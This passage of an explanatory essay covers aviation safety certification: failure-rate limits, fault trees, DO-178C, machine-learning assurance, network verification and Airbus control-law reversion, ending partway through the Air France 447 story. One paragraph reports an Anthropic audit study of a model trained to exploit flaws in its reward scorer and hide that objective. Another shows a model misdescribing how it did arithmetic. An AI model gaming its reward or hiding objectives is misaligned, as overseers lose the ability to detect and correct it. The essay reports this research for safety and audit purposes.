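The figure goes back to British regulators in the 1960s, who were working out requirements for Concorde. As the FAA recounts it, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that about a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. Accidents of that kind should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible catastrophic failure to check this total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred of them and gave each an equal share:

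1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies the limit to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring at all in that fleet. If all hundred conditions were at their limits, the expected number of catastrophes would be about ten. Nobody has shown that a modern airliner has only a hundred such conditions. The FAA keeps the limit because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, and says that it is not a target for the accident rate. Meeting the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

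People who set limits for other systems can use the same reasoning, but they should work out their own number from how much total harm is tolerable, how many different failures could contribute to it, and how many copies of the system will run. A million copies of an AI agent running continuously would reach a billion hours in about six weeks.

### A small fault tree

To check whether a design meets its limit, engineers can draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure condition and works back to its causes. The condition might be a thrust reverser opening in flight. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. If one opens in flight, the crew may lose control, so engineers normally treat this as catastrophic.

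In a simplified tree with invented rates, a reverser opens in flight only if something drives it open and the lock that should hold it shut has already failed. A leaking valve drives it open 4 times per million flight hours, and a faulty controller does so once per million. Either is enough, so the engineer adds the rates and gets 5 per million. The lock fails at a rate of 2 per million hours, but nobody notices until mechanics test it. If they test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is broken just before a test is 1,000 × 2 in a million, or 2 in 1,000. Because both must go wrong, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

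| | Lock tested every 1,000 hours | Lock tested every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Something drives the reverser open, per hour | 5 in a million | 5 in a million |
| The lock has already failed | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| The reverser opens in flight, per hour | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |

The design misses the limit by a factor of ten with the longer interval and barely meets it with the shorter one, and only because mechanics find the fault sooner. A second lock would help much more, as long as no single cause could disable both.

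### Failures that nobody notices

The broken lock is a latent failure, meaning one that nobody detects when it happens. Until 2024, American rules allowed an aircraft to fly with a latent failure that needed only one more fault to cause a catastrophe, if the average probability of that catastrophe was low enough. But the average across a fleet can be low while the risk on one aircraft is high. If a latent failure is present on 1 flight in 100,000, and a second failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour would then be fatal, the average risk is 1 in a billion per hour. On an aircraft that already has the latent failure, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per hour, which is 100,000 times the average.

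In 1991 a thrust reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised section 25.1309, uses the accident to illustrate the danger of two failures coinciding. After the crash, the FAA required a third lock on the reverser system, so that it would take three failures instead of two for a reverser to open in flight.

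Under the 2024 rule, manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, for instance with a monitor that warns the crew, and otherwise keep the time for which they can go unnoticed to a minimum. They are exempt where the system would meet its limits even with the latent failure already present. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that:

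- further protection is impractical;
- once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one visible failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The FAA illustrates the last two limits with its own fault tree. In one pair of failures, the visible failure happens once per 10 million hours, and the hidden one has a probability of 4 in 1,000 because mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours. The average risk is 0.4 in a billion per hour, which is within the old limit, but the pair breaks one of the new limits because the aircraft spends too much time one failure away from disaster. In another pair, checks every ten hours keep the hidden failure very rare, but the visible failure happens 2 times per 100,000 hours. That breaks the other limit because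 it is too often for an aircraft with no other protection.

The FAA first proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for every significant latent failure. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply even where several more failures had to follow before the aircraft was in danger, and the FAA moved it into guidance for those cases. The final rule cost manufacturers little because European regulators already had nearly the same requirements. The rule's reasoning also applies outside aviation. If nobody has pressed an AI system's stop button for a year, the button may have failed, and an average over many systems will not reveal that failure.

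### Why testing cannot prove the figure

The obvious way to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours is to run it and count. Suppose it fails at random at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). At the rate for which this probability is 5 per cent, λT is about 3, so after T hours without a failure the tester can be 95 per cent confident that:

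λ < 3 / T.

Three thousand hours without failure therefore support a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000 hours. A claim of less than 1 failure in a billion hours needs 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would still take 340 years. If one of them failed, the programmers would correct the fault and have to start the tests again with the new version.

Software failures can be treated as random even though software does not wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explains why. A program handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly, but the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. If each input has the same small probability p of triggering an error and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least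 one error in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Kpt). The failure rate λ is then K × p.

Butler and Finelli also tested a shortcut. Programs usually improve as programmers find and correct errors, so a statistician can measure the improvement and extrapolate it. They applied such a "reliability growth model" to six experimental programs. In one, removing the first few errors had cut the probability of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. They assumed that each program would keep improving at the same pace until it failed no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, a limit ten times stricter than the one for aviation. On that assumption, finding the last error that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

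Progress slows because programmers tend to find the most frequent errors first. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems that an IBM researcher studied, about a third of the errors each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

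Testing is more feasible for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each input took a tenth of a second to test, the test would take more than a million years for flight controls that process ten inputs per second, but 16 months for a system that receives one input a day. They warned that slow systems usually need longer for each decision, and that someone must also determine whether every answer was right. The airport component might be suitable for such a test because pilots rarely need it and a simulator can produce emergencies quickly. But the results would apply to real flights only if the simulated emergencies resembled those that pilots face.

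A clean record also predicts less than most people would guess. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no previous opinion of a program should expect after watching it run for T hours without failure. Using Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates an initial belief, they found that the probability of a further t hours without failure is:

T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50 per cent. The chance of completing a ten-hour flight is 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent, which would be terrible for an airline. An observer who starts with more confidence gets a better result, but nearly all of it comes from that initial confidence. In one published example, an observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the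 test begins.

### What developers do instead

The controller in the fault tree fails once per million hours, but this figure covers only its hardware. Engineers can measure how often electronic parts break by observing thousands of them. A programming error is present from the first day, and nobody knows how often it will cause a failure, so the calculation leaves it out. The FAA accepts that developers cannot test complex systems exhaustively, so it asks instead for "development assurance", which is systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. This work is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm.

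For software, developers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011. They write down what the software must do, then break this down into requirements detailed enough to program from. They also maintain traceability, which means keeping records that link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. With these records, they can find requirements that still need code, as well as code that should not be there because no requirement calls for it. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose.

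How much of this a developer must do depends on the design assurance level, which normally follows from the worst effect of a failure.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each outcome |
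| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Level A testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, after landing, an aircraft raises panels on its wings, called ground spoilers, which press the wheels onto the runway so that the brakes grip. On early A320s, the spoilers could rise only if both main landing-gear legs carried enough weight or if the wheels were spinning fast enough. These three conditions (left leg, right leg and wheel speed) can combine in eight ways, but testers need only four tests to meet the requirement. For a decision with ten conditions, they may need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

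On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a crosswind. The right wheels touched first and slid over the water without spinning up, and the left wheels stayed in the air for about nine more seconds. The requirement allowed the spoilers to deploy only if both main landing gears were bearing weight or the wheels were spinning fast enough. Neither condition was met, so the spoilers stayed down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Even tests that covered all the code would have missed this problem, because they compare the software with its requirements, and the requirement was wrong for that landing.

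### Whether a careful process is enough

Littlewood and Strigini object that none of this work measures a failure rate. If safety demands a limit of 1 in a billion, they argue, the limit has to cover design errors as well as broken parts. They quote the 1985 edition of the software standard, whose writers set no figure for the probability of remaining errors because they found no way to estimate it that they could trust. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard still gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from the way developers wrote the software. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, who was responsible for avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the Authority could not fully verify the software of the A320, which it had certified.

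A development method's past successes are not enough evidence either. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and an observer had no previous opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a 1 in 12 chance of not being reliable enough. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar software projects are. The permitted rates for catastrophic and hazardous failures differ by a factor of a hundred, but no one has shown that Level A software fails a hundred times less often than Level B software.

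Defenders of the process cite its service record. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents from all causes in about 40 million airline flights in 2024, or one in nearly 6 million. The A320 family alone has flown roughly 300 million hours. In the best-known fatal accidents that involved flight software, including Warsaw and the 737 MAX crashes, the code did what its requirements specified. The process therefore seems good at preventing programming errors but much worse at catching wrong requirements.

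This is strong evidence, but it does not establish a failure rate as low as 1 in a billion per hour. Even if software had never caused a catastrophe in those 300 million hours, the 3/T rule would support only a claim of less than 1 in 100 million per hour. The hours also cover more than one version of the software. In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down in cruise, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer, and about 6,000 aircraft needed a modification, which for most meant returning to an earlier version of the software.

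The good record also depends on manufacturers' caution in changing proven designs, the requirement that no single failure be catastrophic, and the trained pilots on board, so nobody can tell how much of it is due to DO-178C. A company that adopted only the paperwork for its AI system could not expect the same results.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

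Littlewood and Strigini propose designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be extremely reliable. They cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations, under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Other protection had to provide any further reliability the station needed. Testing can support a claim of that size, since about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence in it. An organisation that wants to use an opaque AI system would do better to limit its reliability claims to what it can test.

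### Who checks the evidence

Very little of this evidence is direct measurement, so much depends on who judges it. DO-178C requires independence for some checks, but this means only that the person who verifies a piece of work did not produce it, and the two may be colleagues on the same project with the same deadline.

The regulator is supposed to take a more detached view, but American law lets the FAA delegate much of the approval work to manufacturers. A company with an Organization Designation Authorization has a unit of its own employees who examine designs, witness tests and decide on the FAA's behalf whether the results comply. As early as 1993, congressional auditors reported that designees did up to 95 per cent of certification work. The argument for delegation is that the company's engineers know the aircraft best and that the FAA could not hire enough specialists to replace them.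 But delegation also makes the aircraft more opaque to the regulator, whose staff may see a signed conclusion without the analysis behind it.

The main concern is that the people who sign must answer to both their employer and the FAA. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers and deal with them directly. Under the newer arrangement, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them while the FAA supervised the unit as a whole. In Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

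After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened the system with a 2020 law. The FAA must now approve each member of a large manufacturer's unit, and supervisors who interfere with a member's work face civil penalties. Before the FAA delegates the review of a safety assessment for a critical design feature, it must also check for itself the assumptions about how people will respond. This is a sensible use of a regulator's limited time, because those assumptions can determine the severity class and no test of the software will expose them.

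The law did not remove the conflict of interest. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA reported in 2024 that a reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. Anyone who relies on a safety assessment, whether for an aircraft or an AI system, should therefore find out who classified the failures, who could have rejected the result, and who sets those people's pay.

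## Approving components that were trained, not programmed

Under DO-178C, even an independent and honest reviewer relies mostly on records that link each requirement to code and to tests. The developer of a neural network cannot supply these records in the usual form.

Suppose the component that proposes airports for unplanned landings is a neural network trained on past and simulated diversions. One requirement is that it never proposes a runway shorter than the aircraft needs. In a conventional program, a reviewer could find the lines that compare the two lengths. The network's code only multiplies and adds, and it would look the same if the network had been trained for an unrelated task.

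Measuring how much of the code the tests ran does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. One simulated diversion on a clear day would cover the airport component fully without showing how it handles snow. Failure analysis is also harder. Engineers can still list the ways the output could be wrong, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour that would produce it.

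### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute "learning assurance". As Aviation Today (2021) reported, the agency wanted to move the effort from the code to the data and the learning process. It saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform well enough on new data. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component meets its requirements.

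Developers begin by stating the operating domain, the conditions within which they will show that the component works. For the airport component, these might include the aircraft's weight, the weather, the runway surface and the number of working engines. Reviewers who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least check whether the aircraft was inside the domain at the time. Defining a good domain is hard because it will omit any condition that nobody thought of. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. Developers still lack an agreed way to derive a network's domain from that of the whole system.

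The developer must next show that the data represent the domain. If six conditions matter and the developer divides each into ten ranges, there are a million combinations, and 100,000 examples can cover at most a tenth of them. The developer has to argue that each remaining combination either cannot occur or closely resembles one in the data. The examples must also have the right answers attached. Records of past diversions show the airport each crew chose, which may not have been the best one. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others. Since the domain includes every pilot, this difference is both unfair and a safety defect.

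Controlling the training means recording the data, software and settings that produced each version, so that an investigator can trace a fault to its source. The developer trains the model on the ground and then freezes it. EASA requires developers to qualify their training tools if they want credit for the training process, but it prefers evidence about the frozen model.

Testing for generalisation requires examples that the developer kept out of training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants a numerical bound on how much worse the model could be in service than in tests. One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If the model gets a fraction e of n independent test cases wrong, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is no more than about:

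e + √(3 / 2n).

If a component makes 50 errors in 10,000 test cases, its measured error rate is 0.5 per cent and the upper bound on its true error rate is about 1.7 per cent. Testing four times as many cases would only halve the gap between the two. The bound holds only if the test cases come from the same mix of conditions as real use and the developer has not adjusted the model to do well on them.

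An average error rate can hide a dangerous weakness. If 200 of those 10,000 cases involved snow and 30 of the 50 errors occurred in those cases, the component would be wrong 15 per cent of the time in snow and 0.2 per cent of the time otherwise. Developers therefore need separate results for each important part of the domain.

Robustness means that small disturbances do not cause large changes in the output. A tester might alter the fuel reading by 1 per cent and check that the component does not switch from a long, dry runway to a short, icy one. The tests should also include noisy sensors and unusual conditions.

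After that, the developer must verify the model as installed. Training usually runs on computers with more precise arithmetic than the aircraft's hardware supports. If the trained model scores two airports at 0.501 and 0.499, and the aircraft's computer rounds both to 0.50, the choice may depend on which airport comes first in the list. EASA requires developers to document each such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

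Once the component is in service, the operator has to watch for changes in operating conditions as well as errors. An airline might start flying to a region the data barely covered, or an airport might change the format of its weather reports. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance, drift in the data and unexpected behaviour.

Learning assurance does not overcome the limits of testing, and it cannot establish a failure rate of 1 in a billion. For modest claims, though, it has one advantage over the conventional process, because a well-designed test measures the finished component's performance, which records of careful programming do not.

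### The regulators' positions

Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a standard for machine learning in aviation. Its August 2025 draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before deployment. Developers could not use it for anything above design assurance level C, the level for major failures. It also left out information security and human factors.

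The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but the page for EUROCAE's European working group, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans separate reports on human factors and information security. It also plans a report for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, so the first edition of the standard will probably not cover that technique. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

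The FAA worries mainly that the draft emphasizes how developers work over how the finished model performs. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The criticism is sound because the link between a careful process and a safe product is even less certain for trained components than for conventional software.

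EASA is writing its own rules alongside the standard. It sorts AI systems into four levels according to what they do and how people are involved.

| AI level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts sensor recordings in the background |
| 1 | Assists a person | Proposes airports, and the pilot chooses one |
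| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Selects and flies a route while the pilot watches and can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Chooses an airport and lands with nobody at the controls |

These levels describe how much authority a system has, while design assurance levels describe the harm it could cause, so a system can be low on one scale and high on the other. The airport component is at AI level 1 even if a false runway length could kill everyone on board.

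In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, which is also its response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2, with supervised and unsupervised learning (the latter finds patterns in data without known answers). Rules for reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes large language models, are to follow. The consultation closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September, and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

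EASA's concept papers are further ahead but are not binding. They show applicants what the agency is likely to ask for. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and level 3 systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. The agency is consulting on systems with no human present before it has final rules for those that assist a pilot.

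The FAA has started from individual projects and expects its existing regulations to be adequate for what its 2024 roadmap calls "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service. It treats "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, as a research topic, because nobody can approve each version in advance. An early test was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules. The agreement concerns the method of approval and gives little indication of whether that method would suit a more dangerous function.

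*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), research for the FAA published in June, concludes that aviation needs significant advances in both assurance and certification before it can use such systems safely in critical roles. The project ended in September 2024, so this conclusion applies to the methods of that time. A month later, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE Aerospace published a safety argument for a level A system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. They used "overarching properties", under which a developer argues that the stated requirements capture what people need, that the product meets them, and that anything extra in the product is harmless. The last point is especially hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can cleanly separate the weights that serve a requirement from the rest.

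### Limiting the harm instead of the failure rate

EASA has said it will initially refuse trained components at levels A and B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. This cap gives the regulator control even if it is badly wrong about how often the component fails. Engineers can determine what a wrong output could do to the aircraft without understanding the network. To keep the worst result no more severe than "major", something other than the network must be able to prevent an accident, such as the pilot, a mechanical lock or a simpler computer.

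The cap also limits claims to those that can practically be tested. A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule in the previous section, 300,000 hours without such a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this limit, and a hundred simulators could run those hours in about four months. A hazardous failure is allowed only once in 10 million hours, and the same simulators would need 34 years to test a system against that limit.

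But the cap works only if the component is classified correctly, and the classification may depend on the pilot checking the runway length. If pilots stop checking after a year of correct proposals, a false length could be catastrophic, even though the component would still be classified as level C. EASA prevents one way around the cap by refusing to lower a trained component's level just because it is a small part of a larger system. A cap on each component also does not limit their combined effect, since several networks trained on the same faulty data could fail together.

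The permitted level also depends on the aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system that could make a small drone lose control, because a small drone can do far less damage than an airliner. Developers can then gain experience where mistakes do less harm. That experience will be most useful for airliners if the conditions are similar, but they often differ.

A cap can exclude a system that would prevent more accidents than it caused. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about Proposed Issue 03, describes an exception under which a system with a proven overall safety benefit could qualify for a reduction of one assurance level, unless its failure would be catastrophic. The exception is reasonable in principle, because refusing a safety improvement also leads to deaths. But the estimate of the benefit would depend on the same performance figures that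 the regulator was already unsure about.

### Proving properties of small networks

Testing checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a range. For example, a network might have one input x, between 0 and 1, and two nodes. The first node computes 2x − 1, the second computes 1 − 2x, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The network outputs the sum of the two results, and the engineer wants to prove that this sum never exceeds 1.5.

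Each node can reach 1, so looking at them separately shows only that the output is at most 2. The engineer can prove that the output is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs by considering two cases. When x is at least 0.5, the second node gives 0 and the output is 2x − 1, which is at most 1. When x is smaller, the first node gives 0 and the output is 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

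The number of cases can double with every node. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that avoids checking every case. They tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises drones whether to turn. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 hidden nodes, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or roughly 10⁹⁰.

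Reluplex first solves the network's linear equations without deciding which nodes are on or off. If the solution breaks the rule for some node, Reluplex tries to repair that node. It splits the problem into two cases only when repeated repairs fail, which happens for relatively few nodes. If it finds an input that satisfies all the equations and breaks the safety property, that input is a counterexample. If it rules out every case, it has proved the property.

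One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the researchers checked. It also found an input for which one network wrongly ordered a turn, and it ran out of time on another property.

These proofs concern single pieces of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of them. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole loop of advice and movement for the same early networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew in a straight line. They still found collisions, so the earlier proofs, though correct, had not shown that the networks were safe.

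Verification tools have since become much faster. An annual competition gives each tool a set of networks, properties to check, and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 groups of problems, ranging from the ACAS Xu networks to an image classifier with 138 million weights. For image classifiers, the property is usually that slight changes to a particular photograph do not change the label. One group tests networks that predict how long a machine part will last, and a typical property is that the predicted life must not rise as the sensor readings get worse. The organisers also include networks with hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report a proof.

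The proof about the 138-million-weight network does not mean that engineers can verify every network of that size, because proving that a label stays the same under tiny changes to one photograph is far easier than proving that the network recognises every runway. Nobody can state the second property mathematically, because no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a runway. This problem is worse for a language model, where the property might be "never gives dangerous advice". However, an engineer could state precisely that the airport component must never choose a runway below the required length. A short conventional program that removes such runways from the list would be even easier to verify.

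### Examining large models from the inside

EASA asks developers to explain a model's behaviour well enough for engineers and certifiers to justify it, and separately to give users the information they need during operation. Since 2021 it has also accepted that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. They must then reduce the remaining risk in other ways, and how much risk remains depends on interpretability research.

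In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the model with "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to ideas a person can name. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

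The same study shows why a model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it works. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path and computed the last digit along another. When it was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it traced only part of the calculation for one prompt, and a different prompt could involve a different mechanism.

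Inspection can also reveal faults that the inspectors were not told to expect. In another 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Auditors should therefore ask for more than the ability to send prompts. But because the successful teams had the data as well as the weights, the experiment does not show that examining the internals would have been enough. It also does not measure how often auditors would miss a fault that nobody had planted.

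In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method. OpenAI researchers tried making models easier to read by forcing most of their weights to zero during training. They could then isolate the few parts that a small model used to close a quotation mark in computer code. Such models take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary ones of similar ability, so the method does not yet offer a readable substitute for a leading model.

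Approving a component requires evidence that a dangerous behaviour will not occur anywhere in the operating domain. None of these studies provides this evidence for a large model. They can show that a mechanism exists and affects the output, but the unexplained parts of the model may contain another mechanism with the opposite effect.

The simpler method that did well in DeepMind's comparison is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and estimates, for example, whether a user is planning a cyberattack. Probes need so little computation that they can run all the time, and Google uses them in its Gemini models. DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (January 2026) reports that existing probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Better designs and more varied training data helped. A probe is itself a trained component, so anyone who relies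 on one also needs to know its operating domain and see its test results.

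## Providing a simpler mode to fall back on

A probe that detects a dangerous request prevents harm only if the detection leads to a safer response. EASA's cap on trained components also depends on having a safer alternative. Engineers use the term "reversion" for an automatic or manual switch from a complex mode of operation to a simpler one. Some reversions happen on the ground, as when airlines returned A320s to older software in 2025, but reversions in flight are harder.

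### Airbus's control laws

On the Airbus A330, three primary and two secondary computers apply the control laws. Airbus builds the protections against dangerous manoeuvres into these laws, so switching to a different law also changes the protections (Airbus, 2023).

Under normal law, a pilot who pulls or pushes the stick orders a load factor, which is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. With the stick centred, the computers hold the load factor at 1 and the aircraft keeps its path. They also trim the aircraft, setting the angle of the tailplane to keep the aircraft balanced. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, lists the limits the computers enforce. The nose can rise no more than 30 degrees and drop no more than 15, and other limits apply to bank, load, speed and angle of attack.

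The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning that the air stops flowing smoothly over it and much of the lift disappears. Normal law prevents stalls, but as equipment fails, the aircraft moves to simpler laws.

| Mode | Typical triggers | Protections lost | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 1 | A fault in one air-data unit or in part of the tail | Limits on nose angle; a warning and a nose-down command at low speed replace full stall protection | Much as in normal law |
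| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air-data units, or failure of both engines | The bank limit too, and sometimes all protection against stalling and excessive speed | The stick moves the roll surfaces directly; pitch feels much as before |
| Direct | Failure of all three primary computers or all three inertial units, which sense motion | All | The stick moves the surfaces directly, and the pilot trims by hand |
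| Mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power | All | The pilot has only the trim wheel and the rudder pedals |

The mechanical backup is there to keep the aircraft level while the crew restarts the computers.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, explains that the computers change law partly on the basis of sensor comparisons. An A330 has three separate measurements of airspeed, and the computers normally use the middle one. If the readings are 272, 270 and 180 knots, they reject the 180 and use the average of the other two. If those two later drift too far apart, there is no way to tell which is right, so the computers reject both and change to alternate 2. They also change if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second, because ice in the probes is a more likely cause than a real loss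 of speed. Some settings in the new law no longer depend on speed, which is sound design because a fallback should not need information that has just become unreliable.

When an Airbus switches to alternate law, a message on a central screen names the law and warns that protections are lost, and amber crosses appear on the main flight displays. Airbus's engineers consider it clear which law is in force, but the BEA found that the screen does not distinguish between the versions of alternate law, and that "protections lost" is misleading because the limit on load factor remains.

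Autopilot disconnection is separate from a change of control law, although the two often happen together. When the autopilot disconnects, a pilot has to start flying, and a loud alarm known as the "cavalry charge" makes this hard to miss. A change of law alters how the aircraft responds to whoever is flying it. An A330's autopilot may keep working after a change to alternate law, but never after a change to direct law. On the Boeing 777, the autopilot is unavailable in "secondary mode", the rough equivalent of alternate law. In the worst case, a pilot who was only watching has to take the controls just as the aircraft becomes harder to fly.

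### Air France 447

This happened on the night of 31 May to 1 June 2009 to an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, near storm clouds. The captain had left to rest about ten minutes earlier. Of the two co-pilots, the one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547.

Airliners measure their speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the A330's probes, and one of the displayed speeds fell from 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control did too, and the flight controls changed to a version of alternate 2 without stall protection.

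The co-pilot flying said that he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected this with large movements of the stick while also pulling the nose up. The nose soon rose to 11 degrees and the climb reached 7,000 feet per minute, so the aircraft lost much of its speed. The BEA later simulated the flight as if he had left the stick alone. In the simulation, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its height barely changed.

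The other co-pilot noticed that they had lost their speed readings and read out a series of messages from the screen, none of which showed that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. He told his colleague several times to descend. The colleague lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

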